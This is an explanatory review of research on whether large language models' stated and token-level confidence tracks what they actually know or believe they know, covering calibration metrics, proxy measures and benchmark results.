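# Do Language Models' Probabilities Track What They Believe They Know?

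## What would it mean for a model's probability to track what it believes it knows?

Large language models are neural networks that learn, from very large amounts of text, to predict what comes next in a passage. This also lets them answer questions, but they are wrong often enough that people want some warning of which answers to doubt. The easiest way to get one is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. It will reply with a number or phrase, such as "90%" or "fairly sure". This is its stated confidence, which many papers call verbal or verbalized confidence.

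Researchers usually judge such numbers by their calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When a calibrated system marks answers as 80% likely to be right, 80% of them are. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) ran an early test on question-answering models and found that the probabilities from their output layers were poorly calibrated. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in words in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether Anthropic's models could predict which questions they would get right.

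Lin and colleagues point out that a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, without having any estimate of its own. To track what a model believes it knows, its stated probability has to change with its own assessment of its knowledge, even when that assessment is mistaken. A model that is wrong but sure of its answer should then state a high probability, which would report its confidence accurately but mislead the user.

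### How a model produces an answer and a number

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the mechanism step by step. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

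$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $p_k$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. Software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. For "Who directed Fight Club?" the first token might be "David" and the next "Fincher".

The token probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "David" gets 0.90 and "Fincher", coming after "David", gets 0.98, the answer gets 0.88. A researcher reads this probability from the output layer without asking the model anything. It depends on the exact wording of the answer, so paraphrases can get very different probabilities. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a question about someone who had practised for months for a driving exam, where the correct description, "devoted", got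 a probability of 0.04 and its paraphrase "dedicated" got 0.94.

When a user asks a model how confident it is, the answer is sampled text like the rest of the reply. Lin and colleagues give the example of 952 − 55, to which the model answers 897 and adds "61%". The model also assigns a probability to the string "897", and nothing in the mechanism forces that probability to match the stated 61%. The stated number has a token probability too. A network might put 0.6 on "90" and 0.3 on "80", and the user sees only the one that is sampled. For this reason, Keeling and Street argue that a single report cannot directly reveal a degree of belief, though a hundred reports clustered around 95% might.

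The wording and timing of the request matter too. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer, forbids any reasoning, and offers ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Other researchers ask for a percentage. As *CALIBER* (2026) notes, the position of the request determines what the model can base its number on. It has only the question before it reasons, but afterwards it can also use its reasoning and answer.

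### Actual knowledge, and two ways to score a number against it

Actual knowledge here means how often the model answers a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues measured it by sampling 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and counting the correct ones. If 20 are correct, the model's knowledge of that answer is two thirds.

This measure is usable but a little crude. Guessing inflates it, especially on multiple-choice tests. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gives the example of Gemma-3-12B, a Google model that got 38.6% right on a hard science test with four options per question. If it guessed evenly among the options whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 18% of the answers, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. The measure can also miss knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which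 a model's internal scores rank the right answer above the wrong ones, but the model almost never produces it, even over many attempts.

With actual knowledge in hand, one can score the confidence numbers. The commonest score is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

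$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Zero is perfect.

The other score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with a tie counting as half a win:

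$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) use the psychologists' term for this property, metacognitive sensitivity, and distinguish it from calibration.

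A model can have a perfect ECE and an AUROC no better than chance. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions, gets 950 right, and states 95% confidence every time. All the answers fall into one group, with accuracy 0.95 and confidence 0.95, so the ECE is |0.95 − 0.95| = 0. There are 950 × 50 = 47,500 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and every pair is a tie. Each tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC is 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but its stated confidence does not track which answers are right. If it still states 95% on harder questions and gets only 60% of them right, the ECE rises to 0.35.

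A second model with the same 950 right answers might state 60% whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong. Its AUROC is 1, because every right answer gets a higher probability than every wrong one. Its ECE is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.405, which is very poor. This model is much more interesting than the first for the question of tracking, because a user could learn that 60% means right and 50% means wrong.

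Some papers add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) prefers it to ECE in one respect, because a model can push its ECE towards zero by always predicting its overall accuracy, whereas only the true probabilities minimize the Brier score.

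### Stand-ins for the model's own assessment

Self-assessed knowledge is a model's own estimate of whether it knows something. Researchers can't measure this estimate directly, so they use indirect measures, which they choose partly based on how much access they have to the model. Of the 27 confidence methods in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), 16 work only on open models because they need token probabilities or hidden-layer outputs.

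Token probability is the obvious candidate, since the network computes it anyway. Besides the trouble with paraphrases already described, it has a problem in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Althoubi ran the same weights, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode on and off, and fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals. The formula's weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. With reasoning on, a higher probability therefore predicted a lower chance of being correct, other signals being equal. Althoubi's explanation is that the reasoning has settled the answer before the answer token appears, and the probability then shows how firmly it settled. The sign did not change in the 32-billion-parameter version, where the weight was negative in both modes.

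Output consistency is how strongly a model's repeated answers to one question concentrate on the same answer. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), found that agreement among samples was closely correlated with accuracy on school mathematics problems, and proposed it as an estimate of uncertainty. But agreement also depends on settings outside the model. If two tokens have logits 2 and 0, the leading token gets 88% of the draws at temperature 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2, even though the network is the same. Keeling and Street suggest sampling from the full distribution at the temperature used in training, usually 1, but they add that nobody has yet explained why the spread of answers should reveal a belief.

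Wrong answers that a model repeats every time are a worse problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples per question and picked out the wrong answers that every sample repeated ("self-consistent errors"). Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, these errors held steady or rose slightly as size grew, while other errors became much rarer. On one set of science questions, a consistency measure applied to Llama 3.1 8B separated right answers from other errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.46, slightly below chance.

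To measure P(True), Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question and an answer it has proposed, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and read the probability of "(A)". This avoids much of the paraphrase problem, because the claim is fixed and the model only has to judge it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) uses the probability of "yes" to define a model's credence, or degree of belief. Keeling and Street think this is hasty. A model can also assent with "sure" or "absolutely", or hedge with "probably", and there is no obvious way to add 70% on "yes" to 12% on "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probability. P(True) also concerns whether the answer is correct, which is a question about the world.

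P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the model's estimate, made before it answers, of the probability that it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues gave the network an extra output and trained it on the model's own record of right and wrong answers. A question the model answered correctly 20 times out of 30 went into the training data 20 times as "I know" and 10 times as "I don't know". They meant P(IK) to describe the model's own knowledge, but the training rewards anything that predicts success, and they acknowledge that the output could be learning how hard a question is in general.

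A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, that predicts whether a model's answer is right from the model's activations, or hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes text. To train one, a researcher records the activations for a few thousand answers and labels each answer right or wrong. If the probe works on new questions, the activations contain information about correctness. The model may not use that information, since the probe learned from labels that the model never sees. Keeling and Street note that a probe could succeed even if the activations encoded something other than belief, such as a desire that happened to go along with the truth. Steering tests whether the model uses what the activations encode. The researcher picks a direction in the activations, for instance the average difference between answers with high and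 low stated confidence, adds a multiple of it while the model is running, and checks whether the stated confidence or the rate of declining to answer changes. A change is evidence that the direction has a causal role, but weaker evidence about what the direction means, because adding it may change several things at once.

The last stand-in for what a model believes it knows is its behaviour when it can decline to answer. If it answers, we take that as a sign that it rates its knowledge highly. Dharshan Kumaran, in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), treats this readiness to commit as a signal distinct from correctness. A decision to decline also reflects how bad a wrong answer would be, and two models with the same assessment of their knowledge will decline at different rates if one has learned to be cautious.

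### What "believes" means here

We can talk about a model's beliefs without assuming that it is conscious. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a single hidden number, inferred from some of a model's outputs, that predicts the rest. They took 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they gave the model 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then hid some of the replies and tried to predict them from the number inferred from the others.

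This worked well for highly capable models, where the inferred number ranked the hidden replies correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. In the best models, one plainly stated probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models fitted the scheme less well, and their decisions shifted with the framing. They often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent.

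Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all of these results and still deny that the models hold beliefs. Here, "believes" has the same modest sense, referring to a measurable state that helps predict what the model outputs and does. Keeling and Street leave open whether models have credences in any richer sense, and what follows does not depend on the answer. The beliefs in this experiment concern patients and werewolves, and a model could hold coherent beliefs about those while having a poor idea of which questions it gets right.

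### Four things the number could follow

A model's stated probability could track what the model actually knows, what it believes it knows, or how hard the question would look to any model, regardless of what this one knows. It could also be a default value, such as 95%, that the model gives whatever the question. Mixtures of these are probably common.

The table shows these possibilities for five invented questions, each answered 100 times. It uses consistency, the share of answers that match the most common one, as a proxy for self-assessment, and the accuracy of other models as a proxy for general difficulty.

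| Invented question | This model's 100 answers | Actual knowledge | Self-assessed knowledge | General difficulty | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Capital of France | 100 right | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| B. Mayor of a small town in 1931, whose history was in the training text | 96 right | 96 | 96 | 5 | 95 |
| C. Composer of a certain march | 0 right, the same wrong name 100 times | 0 | 100 | 75 | 95 |
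| D. Release year of a well-known film | 30 right, the rest scattered | 30 | 30 | 90 | 95 |
| E. Number of steps in a remote lighthouse | 2 right, no figure more than 4 times | 2 | 4 | 3 | 95 |
| ECE over all 500 answers | | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| AUROC over all 500 answers | | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Question A can't distinguish the possibilities, since they all predict a number between 95 and 100. A test full of such questions would seem to support any of them. Question C is the one that separates actual from self-assessed knowledge, because its accuracy is 0 and its consistency is 1. A model that gives 100 on question C is reporting its self-assessment faithfully, but that assessment is wrong.

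The prediction for C does depend on the stand-in. Probes that Tan and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B still separated right answers from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.92 for ordinary errors. So the activations can carry some trace of a mistake that the answers don't reveal, and a number that followed this trace would be below 100.

Two numbers can have similar AUROCs even when they track different things. In the AUROC row, the number that follows self-assessment scores 0.69 and the one that follows general difficulty scores 0.71, although they differ greatly on B and D. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with a simulation of 100,000 questions, each with its own difficulty and ten simulated answers. A number based only on the question's difficulty, whatever the answer, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.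 A constant 50% had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50.

In that simulation, a question's difficulty was also the simulated model's own chance of failing it, so a probability that tracked difficulty also tracked knowledge. Real models differ in what they know and even in the errors they repeat. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Because of these differences, some questions, like B and D, are easy for the model being tested and hard for others, or the reverse. An experimenter needs such questions to tell whether the model's probability tracks its own knowledge or the question's general difficulty.

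## Does stated confidence rise and fall with what the model actually knows?

The earliest tests of calibration in language models measured confidence without asking the models for a number. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues read the token probability that T5, BART and GPT-2 each assigned to every candidate answer. They divided each probability by the total for all the candidates and treated the highest share as the model's confidence. These shares were often close to 0 or 1, and they had very little to do with whether the answer was right. When asked what oxygen and sugar are the products of, T5 gave "respiration" a share of 1.00 and the correct option, "photosynthesis", 0.00. Extra training on sets of candidate answers raised the share for "photosynthesis" to 0.83.

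Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues got a much more encouraging result from larger models, with up to 52 billion parameters. They labelled the options with letters and read the probability of each letter, so the wording of an answer no longer mattered. The biggest models were well calibrated on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few solved examples. But replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, and models that Anthropic had trained further on human feedback looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature.

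The same team used P(True) to test whether models could judge their own answers to open questions in trivia, arithmetic, word problems, story completion and programming. They showed the 52-billion-parameter model several of its own attempts and asked it to judge one. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right more often than its answers overall. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved the calibration of these judgements more than their AUROC, which measures how well they rank right answers above wrong ones. So the model could already rank its answers fairly well, and the examples mainly corrected the probabilities it gave them.

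These were still probabilities read from the network. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong and colleagues examined the confidence that models state as a number, and the results were worse. Summarizing that paper and a later one by Yang and colleagues, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues report in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) that stated confidence was systematically too high and depended heavily on the prompt, and that no way of asking for it was best in every case.

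### Eleven models and six sets of questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), is the fullest recent test of stated confidence. The researchers committed to their main analyses in advance. They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, which are now at least a generation old. Five were reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and six were ordinary chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.

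Five of the six question sets already existed, and the researchers built the sixth, LifeEval. BoolQ has true-or-false trivia questions and SciQ has multiple-choice science questions. The LSAT set has logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam, and the SAT set has questions about reading passages. In HaluEval, the model judges answers it did not write, about half of which are fabricated. On the multiple-choice sets, a model reasoned briefly and then gave a probability for every option. Its confidence was the probability it gave to the option it favoured.

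On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The sets differ a lot, though, as the averages of the eleven models' published scores show:

| Question set | Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic puzzles | 59 | 84 | +25 |
| HaluEval | 52 | 69 | +17 |
| BoolQ | 82 | 92 | +10 |
| LifeEval | 53 | 61 | +7 |
| SciQ | 96 | 91 | −5 |
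| SAT reading | 94 | 82 | −12 |

(Counting the six sets equally gives 80% confidence and 73% accuracy, which is a similar gap.)

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. In the 1970s, they documented that people are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. The effect implies that confidence changes less than accuracy does. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% on an easy test to 55% on a hard one, while its average confidence falls only from 90% to 75%. The model is 5 points underconfident on the easy test and 20 points overconfident on the hard one, even though its confidence fell when its accuracy did.

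Some models in this study did worse than that. Claude Haiku 3 got 29% of the logic puzzles and 88% of the reading questions right, but its average confidence was almost the same on both, at 67% for the puzzles and 68% for the reading. GPT-4o got 36% of the puzzles and 93% of the reading questions right, but its average confidence was higher on the puzzles (86%) than on the reading (79%).

All eleven models also answered the same logic puzzles. Four of them (o3, DeepSeek-R1 and the two Gemini models) got 95 to 97% right, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven averaged 37% right, with an average confidence of 78%. The groups differed by 59 percentage points in accuracy but only 16 in confidence. This is some evidence that a model's stated confidence responds to what it can do, though the response is weak.

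Stated confidence tracks accuracy better within the question sets. When Michael and colleagues grouped answers by stated confidence, they found a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy. A model can therefore give useful warnings about particular answers even when its average confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy on the whole test.

The researchers kept only questions for which every model gave a usable reply, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases like "maybe", because they had not planned a way to score them. HaluEval's prompt, unusually, tells the model that the supplied answer is its own earlier one. Nearly half of these answers were wrong, but Claude Sonnet 4 gave them an average confidence of 96%, while o3 gave them 54%.

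Michael and colleagues prefer a statistical explanation of the hard-easy effect, though they think human feedback may well push stated confidence up. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy does, so it will be too high when accuracy is low and too low when accuracy is high. An overall figure such as "9 points overconfident" therefore depends partly on how many hard questions the researchers included.

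The effect may not apply to every kind of confidence. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and the calibration error of the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. But a simple correlation could miss errors that are large at both high and low accuracy and small in between, so this is only weak evidence that the effect is specific to stated confidence.

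### A task where the right probability is known

Ordinary tests show only whether each answer was right, so estimating how confident the model should have been takes many answers. LifeEval avoids this problem. In a typical question, the model has to guess the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, and give the probability that its guess is within 5 years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the starting age or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

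US Social Security life tables give the chance $q_i(s)$ that a person of sex $s$ who reaches age $i$ will die at that age. For a person who has reached age $a$, the chance that a guess of $k$ is within $r$ years is

$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s),\qquad S_i(a,s)=\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr)$$

$S_i$ is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, and multiplying it by $q_i$ gives the chance of dying at age $i$. The sum adds these chances for all the ages inside the margin. For example, if 3% of the group die at each age from 73 to 83, a guess of 78 with a margin of 5 years covers eleven ages and has a 33% chance of being right, so a well-calibrated model would state 33%.

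The models guessed ages well. A perfect guesser would have averaged 56.8%, and ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 55%. They differed mainly in the confidence they stated. With a margin of 1 year, the guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right, and the models stated 34.2% on average. With a margin of 20 years, the chance was 92.0%, and they stated 80.5%. The true probability rose by 82 points and stated confidence by 46, a little over half as much. On a straight line between these two results, the models are overconfident when the true probability is below about 66% and underconfident when it is above that.

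The reasoning models' stated confidence tracked the true probability much more closely, with a correlation across questions that averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for chat models. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew as questions got harder, defining difficulty as 1 minus the best achievable probability. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means that it hardly moves. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. Because the guesses were close to the best possible, the reasoning models' confidence followed roughly five sixths of the change in difficulty and the chat models' about a quarter. Claude Haiku 3, with a slope of 0.996, averaged 80% confidence and barely adjusted for whether its answer had to be within 1 year or 20 years of the truth.

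One objection is that the life tables are public, so some models may have memorized them. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in 71% of DeepSeek-R1's replies and half of o3's. When they kept only replies with no such evidence, the hard-easy effect remained. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still did well, with a slope of 0.18 on 692 questions. The slope for o3 rose from 0.19 to 0.41, but that is based on only 36 questions, too few to say much. Besides, memorized tables are a form of knowledge, so a model that has them ought to be more precise about its chances of being right.

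A bigger limitation here is that the difficulty is visible in the prompt. A model can work out that an estimate is less likely to be within 1 year of the right answer than within 20 without recalling anything about the fact in question. Doing well on LifeEval therefore shows that a model can turn visible difficulty into a sensible probability, but not that it can tell which facts it knows.

### Are weaker models more overconfident?

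Overconfidence also varies between models. In humans, the Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, looked for it by giving four models 6,000 questions each and asking for a confidence from 0 to 100. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 got 23% right with an average confidence of 96%. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 71% right with an average confidence of 98%, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 75% right with 86%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81% right with 99.5%.

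Confidence varied by only 14 points across the four models, while accuracy varied by 58. When every model states high confidence, the least accurate one will have the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, even if it assesses itself no differently from the others. The gap can therefore appear without the Dunning-Kruger-like pattern for which Ghosh and Panday consider it compelling evidence. Calibration also didn't consistently improve with accuracy, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model but had a worse ECE than Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.185 against 0.122).

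Something also seems to have gone wrong with the data. Ghosh and Panday report a standard deviation of 41.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence, which they read as healthy variation. But on a scale from 0 to 100, numbers that average 86.0 can't have a standard deviation above about 35. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16.1 around a mean of 99.5, is also impossible, because the limit there is about 7. Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, a test with four options where random guessing would get 25%. Errors in reading or scoring the replies could produce results like these. The study is therefore weak evidence for any claim about a particular model, including the claim that Kimi K2 is unusually overconfident.

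### Published scores for recent models

Developers and benchmark makers now publish calibration scores alongside accuracy. A prominent source of these scores is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions from the company Scale AI and the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The Center counts miscalibration on this exam as one of six hazards in its Risk Index, described in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

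The exam's score differs a little from ECE. It squares the gap in each group of answers before averaging, and then takes the square root:

$$\text{RMS calibration error}=\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr)^2}$$

Large gaps count for more this way. The formula also sets a limit on how confident a model can have been, because a root mean square is never smaller than the plain average. Average confidence therefore can't exceed accuracy plus calibration error. The last column of the table below applies this to Scale AI's scores from February 2026, as the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists them:

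| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Highest possible average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |

Accuracy varies by 40 points here, but the upper limits on average stated confidence all lie between 80% and 96%. The actual averages may be lower. Still, these figures are consistent with calibration improving mostly because models answer more questions correctly while stating about the same confidence as before.

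When *Humanity's Last Exam* first appeared, models typically scored below 10%, with calibration errors above 80. In late November 2026, the most accurate of the 55 entries on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 reached 46.1% at a high effort setting, but the leaderboard gives no calibration error for it. Two other entries have almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, with calibration errors of 20 and 51. The better-calibrated entry's average confidence can't have been above about 67%, so equally capable models can differ a great deal in the confidence they state.

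Lower stated confidence is not always a sign of better self-knowledge, because a generally cautious model will look well calibrated on a very hard test and poorly calibrated on an easy one. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) noticed that these two models had much lower calibration errors on the exam than their predecessors. In the study by Michael and colleagues, o3 also stated modest confidence on easy tests. It averaged 76% confidence on the SAT reading questions but got 98% right, which gave it the worst ECE of the five reasoning models on that test.

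The exam also selects for overconfidence, because its screening keeps questions that look answerable but that models get wrong. Its makers accepted a short-answer question for human review only if several leading models got it wrong, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter or a similar one for multiple-choice questions. The selection matters less for later models that weren't part of the filter, and the exam is getting easier for them. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80% on a refined subset of 1,000 questions from September 2026, so it would look well calibrated there even if it stated 85% confidence on every answer.

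Most people who use a chatbot never ask it for a percentage and rely instead on the wording of its answer. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact assessed that wording in October 2026 in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, for which its staff put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. One of their five criteria, transparency, includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limitations. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. This is a useful check on deployed products, but a judgement about hedging can't be turned into a calibration score because it doesn't specify how often a hedged answer should be wrong.

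### Why AUROC varies so much between studies

Studies disagree widely about how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In Ghosh and Panday's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence had almost no correlation with its correctness (0.01). Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 in September 2026 and found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Both studies used questions from TriviaQA, a collection of open-ended trivia. Newer models and better data handling may explain part of the difference, but AUROC also depends on the test in ways unrelated to self-knowledge.

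The mix of easy and hard questions affects AUROC most. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 easy questions right and 15 of 100 hard ones, and states 90% confidence for every easy question and 60% for every hard one. Within each group its AUROC is 0.5, because its stated confidence never varies. If we pool the 200 questions, the AUROC rises to 0.90, since most right answers are in the easy group and most wrong ones are in the hard group. The model's confidence only separates easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help on a test where every question is hard. The same model can therefore score 0.90 in one paper and 0.5 in another.

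Answer format also changes the result, because it affects how often guesses succeed. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100, guesses the other 40, and always states its true chance of being right. On open-ended questions where all its guesses fail, its AUROC would be 1. With four options, 10 of its guesses would be right, but it would state the same confidence for those as for the 30 that are wrong, so its AUROC would drop to 0.93. On true-or-false questions, it would drop to 0.88.

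Errors in the answer key do similar damage. If the key marks a correct answer as wrong, a model that was rightly confident appears overconfident. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that their automatic scoring had marked as an error. One was "Hazell", where the key had "James Hazell". In another, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct. Of DeepSeek Flash's 14 apparent errors, four were correct answers and one concerned the disputed origin of French fries, which left nine. Even if the model had separated those nine perfectly from its right answers, leaving the other five confident answers marked as wrong would have lowered its AUROC to about 0.82.

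This check was a good idea, but the researchers didn't look for wrong answers that the key had accepted, so it could only lower the error count. Humanity's Last Exam has had problems with its answer key too. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's makers partly replicated this finding.

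The TriviaQA results of Meyer and colleagues come from favourable conditions, with open-ended questions and a corrected answer key, and they are based on very few errors. The team kept 99 of its 100 questions. DeepSeek Flash got 9 of those wrong and Claude Sonnet 5 got 8. One more wrong answer from DeepSeek, stated with greater confidence than all its right ones, would have cut its AUROC from 0.956 to 0.86. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this and call their intervals descriptive. Their result makes it likely that stated confidence in some recent models helps predict whether their trivia answers are right, but the second decimal place of the AUROC means very little.

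They also asked each model, in a separate request, to rate its confidence in the same answers again. DeepSeek Flash's average confidence was then 78%, although 91% of its answers were correct, and its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.13. When they reworded that request or asked for the probability of being wrong, individual scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4 and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 80%. The questions and answers were identical each time, so these changes can't have come from a change in what the models knew.

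## How often does a model just give its usual number?

A model that states 95% on almost every question can have a good ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't track whether its answers are right. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured how close six models from 2025 and early 2026 come to giving the same number every time. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects; 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K; and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. After each answer, the model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The temperature was 0, so the software always picked the most probable token.

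| Model | Usual number | Share of replies (%) | Right when it states that number (%) | Right overall (%) | Share of three commonest numbers (%) | Different numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1 | 85 | 81 | 85.3 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6 | 79 | 76 | 78.2 | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2 | 83 | 79 | 88.6 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9 | 76 | 72 | 81.5 | 24 |
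| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4 | 79 | 78 | 92.1 | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8 | 71 | 68 | 90.3 | 15 |

The three most common numbers made up 78.2% to 92.1% of each model's replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers available. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68.4% of the questions but got only 79% of those right, so high accuracy doesn't explain the repetition. It got 78% right overall, so a reply of 100 gives a user almost no information. GPT-5.2's usual reply of 95 is slightly more useful, since the model got 85% of those answers right, compared with 81% overall.

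Dai and Wang also summarize the clustering as entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next number is:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of replies that state the number $k$. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a model that used all 101 numbers equally often would have 6.66 bits. The published figures run from 0.95 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 1.88 for Llama 4 Maverick, which is like choosing among roughly two to four equally likely numbers. But all six figures are too low to match the shares in the table. For example, if Gemini's most common number makes up 68.4% of its replies and its top three make up 92.1%, its entropy must be at least 1.37 bits. Even if the shares are right, no model's entropy could be more than about 3 bits, so the clustering is severe whichever figures are wrong.

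Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also found that models' stated confidence clustered at high values, even when the answers were wrong. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, they sampled ten replies per question from three small reasoning models, and fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%. Some results are more extreme. Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 100 on over 98% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports near-maximum confidence in over 90% of replies from instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

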